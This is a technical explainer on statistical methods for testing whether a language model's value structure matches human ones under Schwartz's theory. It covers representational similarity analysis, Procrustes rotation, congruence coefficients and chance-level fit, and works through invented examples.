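# Statistical methods for testing whether two value structures match

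## What is a value structure, and what would it mean for two to match?

A value structure is the pattern of relations among a set of values: which ones go together, which conflict, and how strongly. Psychologists have mapped these patterns in people since the 1980s, mostly with questionnaires. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and comparing the results with human ones. The comparison needs statistics because two structures estimated from data are never identical, and two unrelated ones can look alike by chance. The main tools come from several fields. Representational similarity analysis, from neuroscience, correlates two tables of distances between values. Procrustes rotation, from psychometrics, rotates one map of values to fit another as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment, from machine learning,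 measures how alike two tables of similarities are. Permutation tests shuffle the value labels repeatedly to show what scores would arise by chance.

### Schwartz's theory

Most of this work is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. A value is therefore broader than an attitude. Obedience, for example, can matter to someone at work, at school and at home. Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with others, and what groups need to survive. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how he started from an older survey by Milton Rokeach, who had people rank two lists of 18 values.

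| Higher-order group | Basic values, in order around the circle | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independence and new experience |
| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure, with a share in both neighbouring groups |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | One's own success and status |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, restraint, resistance to change |
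| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of friends, strangers and nature |

Schwartz's central claim is that pursuing one of the ten values can help or hinder pursuing another. Someone who seeks personal success also strengthens their position over other people, so achievement and power are compatible. Seeking success can also get in the way of helping friends, so achievement and benevolence conflict. The value circle arranges all ten accordingly, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Because it is a circle, universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top.

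Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour circle, where colours blend into one another and can be divided into any number of slices. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the value circle into 19. It splits six of the ten original values (universalism, for example, becomes tolerance, concern for society and care for nature) and adds humility and face (protecting one's public image). The number of values matters for any later comparison, since four values form 6 pairs, ten form 45, and 19 form 171.

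The theory specifies only the order of the values around the circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) draw them at equal intervals but attach no meaning to the spacing. Even the order doesn't always hold in real data. In the 15 samples of the 2012 study, benevolence and universalism had largely swapped places. Comparing a model with the theoretical circle is therefore different from comparing it with actual human answers.

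### From answers to a structure

In Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rated 57 abstract values, such as social justice or wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives. Adolescents and people with little schooling struggled with it. He then developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which each item describes a person without using the word "value". One portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich", and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. A 40-item version covers the ten basic values, and the European Social Survey, a repeated survey across many countries, uses a 21-item version. The current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

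People use rating scales differently. Some rate nearly everything as important, while others stay near the middle. If uncorrected, these differences raise all the correlations between values, so researchers commonly subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. This step, called centring, leaves scores that show how important each value is to a person relative to their other values.

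The subtraction makes each person's centred scores sum to zero, so a higher score on one value must be offset by lower scores on others. If *k* values have equal variances, their correlations then average exactly −1/(*k* − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for 19. Centred data therefore show some conflict among values whatever people believe, so the evidence for Schwartz's theory lies in which pairs conflict.

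The next step is to correlate every pair of values across respondents. Schwartz reports correlations for Israeli students who filled in both of his questionnaires, after a correction for how each student used the scales. Their PVQ scores for power correlated .60 with power in the older survey and .39 with achievement, its neighbour on the circle. The correlation with universalism, on the far side of the circle, was −.43. The full table of correlations for one set of answers is the correlation matrix, the most direct form of the value structure. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a distance, here 0.61 between power and achievement and 1.43 between power and universalism. The table of distances for every pair is a dissimilarity matrix, which neuroscientists call a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

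A table of 171 distances is hard to take in, so multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns it into a map. A program places each value as a point on a plane and moves the points until the distances between them match those in the table as closely as it can make them. Two dimensions can seldom reproduce all the distances exactly, so some misfit usually remains. Rotating or flipping the map doesn't change any of its distances, so two maps must be aligned before their coordinates can be meaningfully compared.

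A map also depends on the arrangement the program starts from and on the questions asked. Schwartz and colleagues started their program from the theorised circle, which could have biased the map towards the theory, though they report very similar results from a standard start that did not use the circle. In a Dutch pilot of the European Social Survey, with 223 respondents, one item on religious belief correlated negatively with so many others that it landed at the edge of the map and distorted the rest, so Schwartz rewrote it.

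The other common way to picture a value structure is as a network. Each value is a node, and a link between two values is their partial correlation, which *Family external social support as a bridge to humanistic care* defines as the association that remains after holding every other variable in the network constant. Two values can correlate strongly and still have no link if a third value accounts for their correlation. In *Exploring inclusiveness towards immigrants as related to basic values*, networks of the ten basic values for four groups of respondents contain between 33 and 39 of the 45 possible links.

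### The profile and the structure

A group's value profile is the average importance it gives each value, or the resulting ranking, and is separate from its value structure, which is how the values relate to one another. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction between value hierarchies and value structure, and treat the theory's central claim as one about structure.

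An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two groups rate four values from 1 to 6, and each group is split evenly into two camps.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, one half | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Group A, other half | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Group A, average** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| Group B, one half | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Group B, other half | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
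| **Group B, average** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The two groups have identical averages, so their profiles match perfectly. In group A, benevolence and universalism correlate positively with each other and negatively with achievement and power, much as on Schwartz's circle. In group B, people who care more about benevolence tend to care less about universalism and more about achievement. Four of the six pairs of values have correlations of opposite sign in the two groups. Conversely, adding two points to everyone's power score in group A would change its profile but none of its correlations.

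Researchers compare a language model's value structure with people's because a model could reproduce the average human answer to every item and still trade values off differently. On Schwartz's account, these trade-offs guide action. In his example, going to church may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and stimulation. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, therefore examine the ranking of values separately from the correlations between them. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) also tests separately whether values relate to one another in simulated populations as they do in people. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses the Q-sort, in which a respondent places statements into a fixed number of ranked slots. Respondents cannot rate every statement highly, so the task reveals their trade-offs.

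The idea is awkward to apply to models because a correlation needs respondents who differ. A thousand people differ naturally, but with a single model the researcher has to create the variation, for instance by asking the model to play many different characters. Replicates, which are repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt, are another source, but they may hardly vary. Rozen and colleagues could not compute the correlations for one model with its randomness setting at zero, because its scores on some values never changed. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, raise the deeper question of construct equivalence, which is whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person.

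### Three meanings of "match"

A researcher who reports that a model's value structure matches the human one may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own test: that the two structures are related at all, that they are as similar as those of two human groups, or that they are the same.

Two structures can be shown to be related only if their similarity exceeds the chance level, the score expected if they were unrelated. The chance level is often well above zero, because a program that can turn, flip and stretch one map to fit another will find some fit between almost any two maps. A permutation test estimates the chance level by shuffling the labels, so that power might sit where tradition was, and recomputing the score, usually thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. Schwartz set a comparable standard for the order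 of values around the circle. He counted the moves needed to turn an observed circle into the theorised one, with each move reordering one pair of values. A random arrangement would rarely need fewer than five moves (p < .01), and the Dutch and British pilot samples each needed 1.5.

The number of possible arrangements limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests whether six kinds of moral concern fall into two groups of three inside a model, using all 20 ways of assigning them. The statistic is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between them. Swapping the two groups doesn't change it, so the 20 assignments are really 10 different splits, each counted twice, and even a perfect result cannot have a p-value below 0.10. With 19 values, the problem is the opposite, because there are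 so many arrangements that quite a modest resemblance can pass the test easily.

Testing the claim that a model is as close to people as people are to each other requires computing the same score between two human groups. Human groups broadly share the circle, but their data are noisy. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, the three humility items had an average Cronbach's alpha (an index of how consistently people answer related items, where 1 is perfect) of only .47. The noise ceiling is the highest score that even a correct model could reach, given the noise and variation in the human data. A model that scores .80 falls clearly short if two human samples agree at .95, but does as well as could be expected if they agree at only .80.

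Those scores are also uncertain, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. It draws new samples from the data with replacement, so that some respondents appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score each time. The spread of the results indicates how different the score might have been with other respondents. A permutation test also recomputes a score thousands of times, but it shuffles the data to break the relation under study and estimate what scores chance would produce, whereas the bootstrap keeps the relation and measures how much its estimate varies across samples. *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* uses both in its network analysis, with 5,000 resamples to check how stable the links are and 5,000 shuffles to check whether each link is stronger than expected by chance.

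It is hardest to show that two structures are the same. Failing to find a difference proves little, because small samples can miss real differences. With large samples or precise measures, a test of exact equality will reject even when the difference is trivial. The European Social Survey's methodologists faced the second problem when they checked whether the two sentences of a PVQ item, one about importance and one about liking or wanting, measure the same thing. For three items, they tested whether the correlation between the two sentences, corrected for measurement error, was exactly 1. They could reject this in the Dutch data, but the estimates were .85, .91 and .95, and they decided to treat the sentences as equivalent for practical purposes, which seems generous for the item at .85.

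Cieciuch and colleagues tested whether the items for the 19 values work similarly enough in eight countries to allow comparisons of national averages. On the same data, 10 of the 19 values had passed a test of exact equality, and all 19 passed a test that tolerates small differences. Because the result can depend on how much difference the test allows, anyone who wants to call two value structures the same has to say in advance how large a difference they will accept.

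## How does representational similarity analysis compare two structures?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating the distances between items in one with the distances between the same items in the other. The systems' parts, such as respondents, don't need to be paired up. A thousand people and a language model playing 200 characters have no respondents in common, but both yield a distance between power and achievement, another between power and tradition, and so on for every pair of values.

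The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced the method in 2008 to solve the same problem in brain research. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how they compared human brain scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. No spot in a scan corresponds to a particular monkey neuron, but both species had seen the same pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The team therefore calculated how differently each species' brains responded to any two pictures, and the two tables of distances were very similar.

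### From two tables to one score

Representational similarity analysis starts with items that both systems can respond to, such as ten values. For each system, the researcher computes the dissimilarity between every pair of items and puts the results in a table. Each table is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so the researcher keeps only the upper triangle, which contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dissimilarities for *n* items. The researcher then lists these in the same order for both systems and correlates the two lists.

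The researcher still has to choose how to measure dissimilarity and how to compare the lists. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main options for both. In the table below, *x* and *y* are the scores that the same respondents give to two values.

| Dissimilarity | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 1 − *r*(*x*, *y*) | Each value's average importance, and how widely its scores spread |
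| Euclidean distance | √Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² | Nothing, so averages, spread and noise all count |
| Cross-validated squared distance | Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)(*xᵢ′* − *yᵢ′*), where the dashes mark a second, independent measurement | Noise that differs between the two measurements, on average |

Neuroscientists now tend to prefer Euclidean and cross-validated distances, but the correlation distance suits value structures better because it ignores the value profile. With just two respondents, one from each half of group A in the earlier example, the Euclidean distance between universalism and power is 4. Adding two points to everyone's power score reduces it to 2.8, although the relation between the two values hasn't changed. The correlation distance stays at 2, its maximum.

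The correlation distance is unreliable for a value that nearly everyone rates the same, because the little variation that remains is mostly noise. That noise doesn't correlate with the ratings of other values, so the value ends up at a distance of about 1 from all of them. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn of this for brain regions that barely respond to a stimulus, and the same risk applies to language models whose repeated answers hardly vary.

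For comparing the lists, call them *d* and *e*, each with *m* distances.

| Comparator | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Σ*dᵢeᵢ* / √(Σ*dᵢ*² × Σ*eᵢ*²) | Overall scale |
| Pearson | The same, after subtracting each list's mean | Scale, and any constant added to every distance |
| Spearman | Pearson on the ranks | Everything except order |
| Kendall's tau-a | (agreements − disagreements in order) / (*m*(*m* − 1)/2) | Everything except order; a tie counts as neither |
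| Whitened cosine | *d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*e* / √(*d*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*d* × *e*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*e*), where *V* is the covariance matrix of the errors in the distances | Scale; it also gives less weight to errors that distances share |

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has uncentred correlations among the four higher-order values for people and for two language models, A and B. The numbers are invented, and the correlation distance is in brackets.

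| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, self-enhancement | .40 (0.60) | .10 (0.90) | .30 (0.70) |
| Openness, self-transcendence | .30 (0.70) | .08 (0.92) | .40 (0.60) |
| Conservation, self-transcendence | .20 (0.80) | .06 (0.94) | .10 (0.90) |
| Self-enhancement, conservation | .10 (0.90) | .04 (0.96) | .20 (0.80) |
| Openness, conservation | .00 (1.00) | .02 (0.98) | −.10 (1.10) |
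| Self-enhancement, self-transcendence | −.10 (1.10) | −.60 (1.60) | .00 (1.00) |

The Pearson correlation uses each distance's deviation from its column's mean. The human mean is 0.85, so the deviations are −.25, −.15, −.05, .05, .15 and .25. Model A's mean is 1.05, so its deviations are −.15, −.13, −.11, −.09, −.07 and .55. The products of the paired deviations add up to .185. The squared deviations add up to .175 for people and .367 for model A, so the correlation is .185/√(.175 × .367), or .73. The same steps for model B give .145/.175, or .83.

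Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the distances. Model A puts all six distances in the human order, so it scores 1. Model B swaps three pairs of neighbouring ranks, so each of its six ranks is off by one. With *m* = 6 distances, the usual formula, 1 minus 6 times the sum of squared rank differences over *m*(*m*² − 1), gives 1 − 36/210, or .83.

Model B is therefore the better match on Pearson and model A on Spearman. Kendall's tau-a is also higher for A, at 1 against .60. But five of model A's distances lie within 0.08 of each other, and with 1,000 respondents the standard error of each correlation is about .03, larger than the gaps of .02 between those distances, so another sample could easily reorder them. Ranking treats a gap of .02 the same as one of .62, so I would not put much trust in model A's perfect score. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not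 mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that, because the result depends on the measure, RSA alone cannot establish that a neural network recognises objects as the brain does.

Spearman correlation can also favour models that predict ties. A crude version of Schwartz's theory predicts only that neighbours on the circle are close and opposites far apart, with four equal short distances and two equal long ones. Although it makes no prediction about order within either group, its Spearman correlation with the invented human data is .83, the same as model B's. Its tau-a is .53, below model B's. In a simulation in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), Spearman ranked two such simplified models above the one that had generated the data, while tau-a ranked the correct model first. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend rho-a,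 which is faster to compute than tau-a and is the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. The crude theory's rho-a is .69.

Cosine can be much more misleading. If a model's six distances ran in exactly the opposite order to the human ones, the Pearson correlation would be −1, but the cosine would be .92 because all the distances are positive. Correlating the full four-by-four tables, including the diagonal, would raise the Pearson correlation to .72 because the zeros on the diagonal always match.

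### Why the usual p-value is wrong

The 45 distances among ten values are not independent, because each value enters nine of them. A badly worded question about power, for example, can shift all nine distances between power and the other values. In general, each of *n* items appears in *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances.

The p-value that software prints next to a correlation assumes independent observations. Under that assumption, a correlation of .15 across the 171 distances between 19 values is significant at the 5% level. With 19 independent observations, the correlation would have to reach .46. The right threshold varies with how strongly the distances depend on each other, which the standard formula doesn't take into account. Shuffling the value labels preserves this dependence because it moves all of a value's distances together.

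The same dependence makes uncertainty harder to estimate. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that adding an item adds a whole row of distances, so they resample people and items together in a two-factor bootstrap. Whitening accounts for shared errors within the score itself. Under simple assumptions about noise, the whitened cosine is equivalent to linear centred kernel alignment.

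Centring constrains the distances further. If four values have equal variances and the researcher subtracts each person's average across them, each value's correlations with the other three must add up to −1. The correlation between openness and self-enhancement must then equal the one between conservation and self-transcendence, and the same holds for the other two ways of splitting the four values into pairs. Any two of these three correlations determine the third, so the six distances contain only two free numbers. An RSA score from four centred values therefore provides almost no evidence about whether two structures match.

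### Noise makes distances too long

Measurement error inflates the squared distance between two values. If a person holds both values equally strongly, their questionnaire scores will still differ a little by chance, and the squared difference is positive whichever score is higher. If every score has independent error with variance σ², the expected squared distance across *N* respondents is the true squared distance plus 2*N*σ².

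Measurement error adds a constant to the squared distances if it is the same for every pair. This doesn't change Pearson or rank correlations on squared distances, but it does change the cosine. If some values have noisier scores than others, or their errors are correlated, the added amount varies between pairs and can change the order of the distances.

Cross-validation removes the bias by measuring everything twice. The researcher multiplies the difference from the first measurement by the difference from the second, instead of squaring one difference. Suppose the true difference is zero and the observed ones are 0.5 and −0.3. Squaring them gives 0.25 and 0.09, both too large, whereas their product is −0.15. Over many respondents, the positive and negative products cancel, and the average is zero, the correct value. Some estimated distances will be negative, and van den Bosch and colleagues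 advise keeping them because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

This depends on the two measurements having independent errors. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) describes a brain-recording dataset in which repeated stimuli violated this assumption. The repetition made object categories look easier to tell apart than they were, by amounts that varied between categories, and so biased a published RSA. Asking a language model the same question twice could cause a similar problem, since any quirk in the wording would affect both answers.

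When distance is defined as one minus the correlation, noise pulls correlations towards zero and distances towards 1. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is .60 and both values have a reliability of .80, the observed correlation is .48. If both are as unreliable as the humility items, which have an alpha of .47, it is .28. Two equally close pairs of values would then appear at distances of 0.52 and 0.72. If the reliabilities are known, dividing the observed correlation by the same square root corrects this.

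### Structure that comes from the task

Noise can also make RSA show a pattern that isn't there. In *Representational structure or task structure*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) re-examined brain scans from a decision-making task with 16 conditions, which fell into three types based on which conditions could follow which. RSA on a region at the front of the brain seemed to recover these types, as if the region represented the task's structure.

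The same analysis run on random numbers produced almost the same pattern of similarities. That pattern explained 84% (±12 percentage points) of the variation in the real off-diagonal similarities.

The cause was the regression used to separate responses that overlap in time. The blood-flow signal in a scan peaks about six seconds after the neurons fire, so the responses to successive events overlap. If *X* is the matrix of event timings, β the true responses and ε the noise, the regression returns β + (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀε. The second term is an error whose structure depends on *X*. Conditions that often follow one another get correlated errors, which RSA measures as similarity.

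Comparing responses from separate scanning sessions helps reduce the bias, as does mixing the order of conditions better. Cai and colleagues also developed a Bayesian version of RSA, which estimates the similarities directly from the raw signal. It greatly reduces the bias but doesn't fully remove it when the signal is very weak.

Value questionnaires can produce the same kind of artefact, even without blood-flow lag. Suppose a 40-item questionnaire has six items for one value, five for another and three each for two more. If everyone answers at random and the researcher centres each person's answers on their average over all 40 items, the first two values will correlate at about −.16 and the last two at about −.08. The correlations differ only because the values have different numbers of items. A large group of people and a large set of model runs, all answering at random, would share this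 pattern, so RSA would show a match. The PVQ-RR avoids this problem by using three items for every value. Running the analysis on random answers first, as Cai and colleagues did with their noise, would reveal other artefacts.

### Same distances, different reasons

Even distances measured without error can match when two systems compare items in different ways. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. In their simplest case, one system judges points on a plane by the straight-line distance between them and another by the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the points form one cluster at the upper left and one at the lower right, both systems put the clusters far apart, and their distance tables correlate highly. If one cluster instead lies directly behind the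 other as seen from the origin, the angle no longer separates them and the correlation is low, even though neither system has changed. The researchers call this dependence on the chosen items the modulation effect.

They then trained image-recognition networks on photographs in ten categories. One network saw the original photographs. Another saw the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that indicated the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel alone. It classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals.

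The RSA score depended on where the researchers placed the pixels. When the distances between pixels mirrored the first network's distances between categories, the two networks matched about as well as two normally trained ones. Other placements gave much lower scores. A network that relied on a small patch in each picture also matched activity in monkey visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

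The researchers chose these placements deliberately, but the mimic effect seems quite likely in practice too, since categories that resemble each other in one respect often do so in others. In their last study, they placed the pixels using only the ordinary grouping of the categories, with those for animate things near each other and those for faces closer still. The resulting networks matched human brain data as well as networks trained on natural pictures did. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they have not shown that the effect explains any published result, and they fault the inferences people draw from RSA more than the method.

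Shared vocabulary is an obvious candidate for such a confound in value questionnaires. Items about power and achievement both tend to mention success and status, so a program that grouped sentences by vocabulary alone could place the two values next to each other, as people do.

One possible defence of RSA appeals to holism, the philosophical view that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. If holism is right, two systems with the same distances between items represent those items alike by definition. This defence works better for values than for vision, because a value structure is a pattern of relations, and someone who claims only that two patterns match need not explain how they arose. The modulation effect is still a problem, though, because a match on one set of items may disappear on another.

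RSA's developers also considered one good score insufficient. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in brain data "a very low bar" and recommend testing several rival models against each other and against the noise ceiling. In the wider dispute over whether neural networks are good models of human vision, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend broad comparisons because they capture the whole landscape of representations without neglecting individual phenomena. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They cite evidence that RSA scores fall sharply when experimenters alter the images in controlled ways, and they say some of the field's leading figures have not addressed their concerns. I think the critics have the stronger argument about confounded items, because comparing more models cannot separate two explanations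 that predict the same distances.

RSA can also miss a real likeness. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four artificial neurons that together encode a direction on a circle. Turning all four neurons' preferred directions by the same angle φ loses no information, because a simple readout can still recover the direction exactly. But the similarity between two directions at right angles is sin φ cos φ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5 as φ changes. In *Representation biases* (2025), networks trained to compute only difficult features sometimes looked more like networks computing easy features from overlapping inputs than like other networks trained on the same tasks.

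Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider range of items and running controlled experiments that separate the competing explanations. For values, an experiment could reword the items so that power and achievement no longer share any vocabulary, then check whether the model still places the two values together.

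## How does Procrustes rotation compare two maps, and how much fit arises by chance?

Procrustes rotation compares two maps of the same items by shifting, rotating, flipping and resizing one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. These changes preserve the relative distances within the map. The method usually works on maps made by multidimensional scaling, whereas representational similarity analysis works on the distances themselves. In 1962, the psychologists John Hurley and Raymond Cattell named a computer program after Procrustes, a robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed.

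Procrustes rotation comes from factor analysis, which reduces many test or questionnaire scores to a few underlying factors. Factor analysts often need to compare factors from different samples. In *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, Crosilla starts the method's history with Peter Schönemann's 1966 solution for the best rotation. Schönemann and Carroll added rescaling in 1970, and the method later spread to the analysis of shapes.

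*A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations* (Borg and Mair, 2022) compares two maps of work values. Soon after German reunification, a survey asked East and West German employees how important 13 aspects of work were to them, such as a high income or good chances of advancement. The East and West German maps are hard to compare by eye because they are oriented differently, but they look quite similar once one is rotated onto the other.

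### Finding the best fit

Let *X* be a table of coordinates for one map, with a row for each value and a column for each dimension, and let *Y* be the same for the other map. The calculation has four steps.

1. Subtract each column's average, so that both maps are centred on the origin.
2. Calculate *C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*, which is a two-by-two table if the maps are flat.
3. Find the singular value decomposition *C* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. It breaks *C* into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. The amounts of stretch, σ₁ and σ₂, are the singular values.
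4. Rotate *Y* by *T* = *VU*ᵀ and multiply it by *s* = (σ₁ + σ₂)/‖*Y*‖², where ‖*Y*‖² is the sum of its squared coordinates.

The misfit is the sum of the squared gaps between matching points, which equals ‖*X*‖² − 2*s* tr(*X*ᵀ*YT*) + *s*²‖*Y*‖². The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. Only the middle term depends on the rotation, so, as Ten Berge notes, minimising the misfit means maximising the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into tr(Σ*V*ᵀ*TU*). Since *V*ᵀ*TU* is itself a rotation or reflection, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace can't exceed σ₁ + σ₂. It reaches that maximum when *T* = *VU*ᵀ.

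The quality of the fit is

*r* = (σ₁ + σ₂)/(‖*X*‖ × ‖*Y*‖).

*r* is the ordinary correlation between the coordinates of the target map and the fitted map. The disparity, 1 − *r*², is the misfit as a share of the target's total squared spread.

As an invented example, suppose people place the four higher-order values at the corners of a diamond, and a model's map has self-enhancement and conservation swapped.

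| Value | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Self-enhancement | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Conservation | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Self-transcendence | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Multiplying the tables gives the matrix *C*, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and singular values 2 and 0. Each map's squared coordinates sum to 4, so ‖*X*‖ and ‖*Y*‖ are both 2. The fit is therefore 2/(2 × 2) = .50, and the disparity is 0.75.

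The scaling factor is 2/4, so the fitted model map is half the size of the human one. Borg and Mair prove that the ratio of the fitted map's size to the target's always equals *r*, so a worse match produces a smaller fitted map. This happens because pulling all the points towards the centre reduces the misfit when they lie in the wrong directions. Researchers sometimes mistake this shrinkage for an error.

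The best *T* may include a reflection. Reflections make no sense in some applications, and ten Berge (2006) proves that an earlier method finds the best fit without one. Comparisons of value maps should allow reflections, because multidimensional scaling can produce a map or its mirror image from the same distances. But allowing them also gives unrelated maps another way to fit by chance.

### The fit between unrelated maps

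Four values can go around a diamond in only three orders, if the starting point and direction don't matter. A random arrangement therefore matches the human one perfectly a third of the time, so even a perfect match on four values is weak evidence that two structures are related. Each of the other two orders gives *r* = .50, which makes the average *r*² across all three orders .50.

The fit expected by chance falls as the number of values grows. The following approximation, which is this report's own, assumes two unrelated two-dimensional maps of *n* values, with independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1.

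Call the top row of *C* (*a*, *b*) and the bottom row (*c*, *d*). Then (σ₁ + σ₂)² is the larger of

*P* = (*a* + *d*)² + (*b* − *c*)² and *Q* = (*a* − *d*)² + (*b* + *c*)².

*P* measures the best fit by rotation alone, and *Q* the best fit with a flip. If the maps are unrelated, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are roughly independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance *n* − 1. The four sums and differences in brackets are then also independent, each with variance 2(*n* − 1). *P* and *Q* are each the sum of two of their squares, so they are independent exponential variables with mean 4(*n* − 1). The larger of two such variables averages 1.5 times their mean, or 6(*n* − 1). Since ‖*X*‖²‖*Y*‖² is about 4(*n* − 1)², the expected *r*² is about 1.5/(*n* − 1).

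The same reasoning gives a significance threshold for *r*² of 3.68/(*n* − 1), which about 5% of unrelated pairs exceed.

| Number of values | Average *r*² by chance | Average disparity by chance | *r*² that 5% of random pairs exceed | Disparity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .17 | 0.83 | .41 | 0.59 |
| 13 | .13 | 0.88 | .31 | 0.69 |
| 19 | .08 | 0.92 | .20 | 0.80 |

The approximation sets the threshold slightly too high when there are few values. For normal coordinates, the probability that rotation alone gives an *r*² above *t* is exactly (1 − *t*)^(*n* − 2), and the probability for a flipped map is the same. The p-value is therefore at most 2(1 − *r*²)^(*n* − 2), where 1 − *r*² is the disparity. For ten values, this lowers the threshold for *r*² from .41 to .37.

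In Borg and Mair's simulations, the average *r* for random maps was .366 with 13 points and .190 with 50, somewhat higher than the .33 and .16 given by the approximate formula. The formula is good enough to spot a published score that is close to chance, but a borderline result needs its own simulation.

A significant result can also be a poor match. With 19 values, a disparity of 0.75 has a p-value of at most 2 × 0.75¹⁷, or .015, yet three quarters of the human map's squared spread remains as misfit. Langeheine (1982), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit*, calls the claim that a map fits better than random maps a "rather weak hypothesis", and illustrates this with colour maps from people with normal and deficient colour vision. When his fit values are converted to correlations, the maps of five colour-deficient people correlate with the normal map at .66 to .97. All five correlations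 exceed the chance threshold of .59, although these people see colours differently from people with normal vision.

### Why the details of the fit matter

Langeheine's simulations covered maps of 5 to 30 objects in two, three and four dimensions. Chance fit fell with more objects and rose with more dimensions, because a map can rotate in more ways in a higher-dimensional space. A two-dimensional map has one angle of rotation, a three-dimensional map has three, and a five-dimensional map has ten. Extending the calculation above gives an expected *r*² of roughly 0.75*k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* dimensions. For 19 values, the average chance disparity therefore falls from 0.92 in two dimensions to about 0.83 in four.

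Chance fit is also higher when the target is an average that includes the map being tested. In 1980, Maimon, Venezia and Lingoes mapped how nine managerial skills related to one another in four groups, then fitted each group's map to the average of all four. The correlations were .91, .66, .73 and .77. Langeheine repeated the procedure with random maps and found that 5% of the correlations exceeded .84, so only the first group's fit was better than chance at the 5% level. With an independent target, the threshold for nine points would have been about .64. Chance fit would be inflated in the same way if a researcher averaged human and model maps and then compared the model's map with that average.

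Maimon and colleagues based their claim of similarity on a looser method, which also moves each point separately towards or away from the centre. This raised the four correlations to between .92 and .96. With the same method, random maps exceeded .97 in 5% of cases, so none of the four correlations was significant.

A permutation test on the real maps gives a better reference distribution than random coordinates do. It preserves the shapes of the maps, and each shuffled fit allows the same rotation, flipping and resizing as the real one.

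The shapes of the maps can greatly affect how much fit arises by chance. Suppose both maps of ten values have one point far from all the others, like the religious item in the Dutch pilot of the European Social Survey. One shuffle in ten will put the two outlying points together, and if they are far enough out, these shuffles will each give an *r* near 1. The real fit then can't reach the 5% level, however good it is, even though it would be highly significant under the formula for random points.

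### Congruence coefficients

Many studies report Tucker's congruence coefficient instead of *r*. As Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, recount, Cyril Burt proposed it in 1948 as an "unadjusted correlation", and Ledyard Tucker's work in 1951 made it popular. It is the same cosine that representational similarity analysis uses:

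φ = Σ*xᵢyᵢ*/√(Σ*xᵢ*² × Σ*yᵢ*²).

The coordinates of centred maps average zero on every dimension, so after a Procrustes fit, φ across all the coordinates equals *r*. The two coefficients differ when the numbers don't average zero, as with distances.

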